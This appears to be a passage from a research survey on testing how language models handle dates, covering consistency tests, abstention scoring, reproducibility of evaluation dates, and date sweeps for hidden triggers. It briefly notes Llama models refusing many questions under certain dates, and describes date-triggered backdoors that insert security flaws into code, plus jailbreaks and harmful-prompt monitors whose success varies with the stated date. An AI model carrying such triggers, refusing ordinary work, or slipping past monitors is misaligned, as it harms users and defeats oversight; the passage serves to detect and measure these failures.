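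The simplest relation for dates is that *changing the format* should not change the answer. A model should give the same date for 10,000 days before "5 April 2025" and 10,000 days before "2025-04-05". Both formats must be unambiguous, which rules out 5/4/2025. Bhatia and colleagues provide material for this test, having written the starting dates of 400 arithmetic questions in five ways. But their main results are accuracy scores, which do not show how often a model's answers differed between formats. If a model scores 60% in each of two formats, it may have got the same questions right both times, or it may have got as many as 80% of the questions right in one format and wrong in the other.

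Wallat, Abdallah and colleagues (2025), in *A Study into Investigating Temporal Robustness of LLMs*, tested other rewordings on six models. Moving the year from the end of a question to the start raised every model's score slightly, by 0.2 to 1.4 points. Replacing the year with a phrase such as "5 years ago" had a much larger effect, and 28–50% of the answers that had been right became wrong. That range overstates the net loss, because it leaves out questions that went from wrong to right. The researchers calculated the number of years from whatever each model gave as the current year, so an error in that year should not have mattered. But the verb-tense experiments showed that a model can give one year as the current year and answer other questions as if it were a different year, which may account for some of the errors.

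Some tests require the answer to change when the date changes. Wallat and colleagues asked Mistral 7B who was prime minister of Pakistan in 1992, and it correctly answered Nawaz Sharif. It also gave his name for 1970, 1995 and 2010, when he did not hold the office.

A second relation is that adding an interval and then subtracting it should return the original date. Adding 250 days to 15 March 2024 gives 20 November, so subtracting 250 days from 20 November should give 15 March. The tester should ask the second question in a new conversation, because the model could otherwise copy the date from the first. The interval must be in days, because adding months or years can require rounding, as *Formalizing Date Arithmetic and Statically Detecting Ambiguities for the Law* (2024) shows. If the program rounds down, one month after 31 January 2027 is 28 February, and one month before that is 28 January,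 not 31 January.

Like other round-trip tests, this one misses errors that cancel out. A model that omits the leap day in 2028 would add 10 days to 25 February and get 7 March instead of 6 March, then subtract 10 days and get 25 February again. No published study seems to have used the full test on a language model. Gaere and von Wangenheim came close by testing the addition of 250 days, but left subtraction for later work.

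Shifting a question by 400 years separates gaps in training coverage from difficulty with the calendar. Any 400 years contain 146,097 days, which is exactly 20,871 weeks (Lang, 2023, *Four Sequences of Length 28 and the Gregorian Calendar*). Every date therefore falls on the same weekday 400 years later, and leap years stay leap years. For instance, 1 March is a Monday in both 2100 and 2500. *Euclidean Affine Functions and Applications to Calendar Algorithms* (2021) proves that the shift moves every date by the same number of days, so the interval between two dates doesn't change. For example, 25 February and 10 March are 14 days apart in both 2024 and 2424.

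If a model answers the 2024 question correctly and the 2424 one wrongly, the likely cause is that its training data contained far fewer dates from 2424, since the calendar rules and the answer are the same for both. Errors on weekday questions are harder to interpret than errors on interval questions, because a model that counts forward from a known weekday in 2000 may fail simply because the calculation to 2424 is much longer. The test should shift dates forward rather than back, since many countries still used the Julian calendar 400 years ago. It doesn't suit questions about Easter, which follows a longer cycle, or about clock times, because nobody knows the daylight saving rules of 2424.

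No published study appears to have tried the 400-year shift on a learned model. The closest is a calendar test by Miao and colleagues, who asked their models questions from the same templates about dates five years apart. But the other calendars' cycles do not match the Gregorian cycle, so the later questions were not exact copies of the earlier ones.

The shift also works on a forecasting model. Because it leaves the month, weekday and day of the year unchanged, any change in the forecast must come from the year or the running count of days. Since older versions of pandas cannot hold dates after 2262, a 28-year shift may be more practical. It preserves weekdays and leap years if both dates fall between 1901 and 2099.

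A tester can also check a set of answers for contradictions. *Existing LLMs Are Not Self-Consistent For Simple Tasks* (2025) describes asking a model which of two people was born first, for every pair in a group. If the model puts Ann before Ben, Ben before Carl and Carl before Ann, the tester can tell that at least one answer is wrong without knowing anyone's birthday. The paper's score is the smallest share of answers the tester would have to remove to eliminate every such loop. In this example, it is one in three.

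### Scoring a refusal to answer

When a time is impossible, the right response is to say that no answer exists. A scoring program can't easily recognise this in free text, so CivilTime-Bench provides the answer `ABSTAIN`. Under the rules in *When 1+1 ≠ 2*, a model earns the point for abstaining only when the reference answer is also `ABSTAIN`. An unreadable answer does not count as abstaining, so a model gets no credit for producing nonsense when the time is impossible.

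Accuracy alone can hide a model that abstains too often or too rarely, so the benchmark defines three further measures:

- abstention-required accuracy, the share of questions without a valid answer on which the model abstains
- over-abstention rate, the share of the other questions on which it abstains anyway
- F1, which combines correct abstentions (TP), unnecessary ones (FP) and missed ones (FN) as 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN)

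Suppose 50 of 500 questions have no valid answer. A model that always abstains scores 100% on the first measure, but its over-abstention rate is also 100% and its F1 is 100/550, or about 0.18.

The fairest tests pair similar questions that call for different responses. A model should abstain when asked to convert 2:30 a.m. on 8 March 2026 in New York to UTC, because the clocks there skipped that time, but it should answer the same question about Phoenix, where the clocks did not change. A model that has only learned to abstain on that date would fail the Phoenix question.

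This format still tells the model that it may abstain, so Das's test, which slipped impossible timestamps into ordinary conversations, is closer to everyday use. Exact scoring also gives zero for both a wrong answer and an unnecessary abstention, although a wrong court deadline can do far more harm than no deadline.

### Looking for deliberately trained triggers

A date sweep is an obvious way to look for a backdoor like the one in *Sleeper Agents*, where models inserted security flaws into code when the prompt gave the year as 2024. The sweep will find such a backdoor only if it includes a date that triggers the behaviour and a task that reveals it. Asking those models multiple-choice questions under 2023 and 2024 might have shown nothing unusual, but checking their code for flaws under both years would have exposed the difference.

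The gradient-guided search could miss the same backdoor. It measures shifts on harmless prompts and gives most of the weight to the first few tokens, so a flaw near the end of a long program would barely affect the measurement. Its designers didn't plant a trigger in the models they tested, so their results don't show whether it can find one. Varying the date in the system prompt would not reliably expose the other kind of backdoor described earlier, which responds to news headlines instead of a stated date.

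A large effect on one date also does not prove tampering. The Llama models refused many questions under certain dates, although nobody is known to have trained them to do so. A tester who finds such a date still has to look at what the model does differently.

### Fixing, logging and reporting the date

In August 2026, the researchers behind *The Date You Didn't Set* examined the code of eleven widely used evaluation tools and leaderboards. None fixed the date by default, and none recorded it as a separate item in its results. Some saved the full prompt, from which someone could recover the date later:

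| Where the tool saves the full prompt | Tools |
|---|---|
| In detailed logs with restricted access | Open LLM Leaderboard |
| In logs, if the user turns them on | lm-evaluation-harness, lighteval |
| In a temporary store of past requests | HELM |
| Nowhere | OpenCompass, EvalPlus, BigCodeBench, AlpacaEval, Arena-Hard-Auto, simple-evals, Qwen2.5-Math |

By default, lighteval also stores the prompt temporarily. Arena-Hard-Auto and simple-evals normally send their questions to a provider's server, so they have no access to any date the provider adds.

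The researchers found 16 papers from major conferences in 2025 and 2026 that had used a model whose template inserts the current date. None gave the date, although 13 named the type of processor and 10 described how the model chose its tokens, which suggests some care over reproducibility. Three of the 16 came with code that could insert a fixed date, but did not mention this in the text.

The researchers advise evaluators to fix the date, log it with every result and report it beside the random seed. Llama's template has a `date_string` setting for fixing the date. With other templates, the evaluator may have to replace the system prompt or edit the template. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues prefer to remove the date where possible and to fix and report it otherwise. Both approaches let others send the model the same prompt later.

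Testing a model with a fixed date makes the results repeatable but hides variation that users will see. Of the jailbreaks that worked on Llama 3.2 3B under a fixed date of 26 April 2026, 54% failed under at least one of eight random dates from 2024 to 2026, but only 2.5% failed under all eight. An attack that is blocked on one date may therefore work on another, and a safety team that tests only one date will miss this.

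The same experiment included monitors, small classifiers that use the model's internal vectors to flag harmful prompts. The researchers trained and adjusted them under the April date, and under that date the simpler type missed 2.4% of harmful prompts on average. It missed 3.7–4.4% under eight dates, mainly in mid-December and mid-January, chosen for shifting the model's output most.

A single fixed date is enough to check whether a software update has changed a model's answers, but it is risky for ranking two models because the date may happen to suit one of them. It would be safer to test both on the same random dates, drawn from the period when people will use the models, and to report the average and spread of each model's scores.
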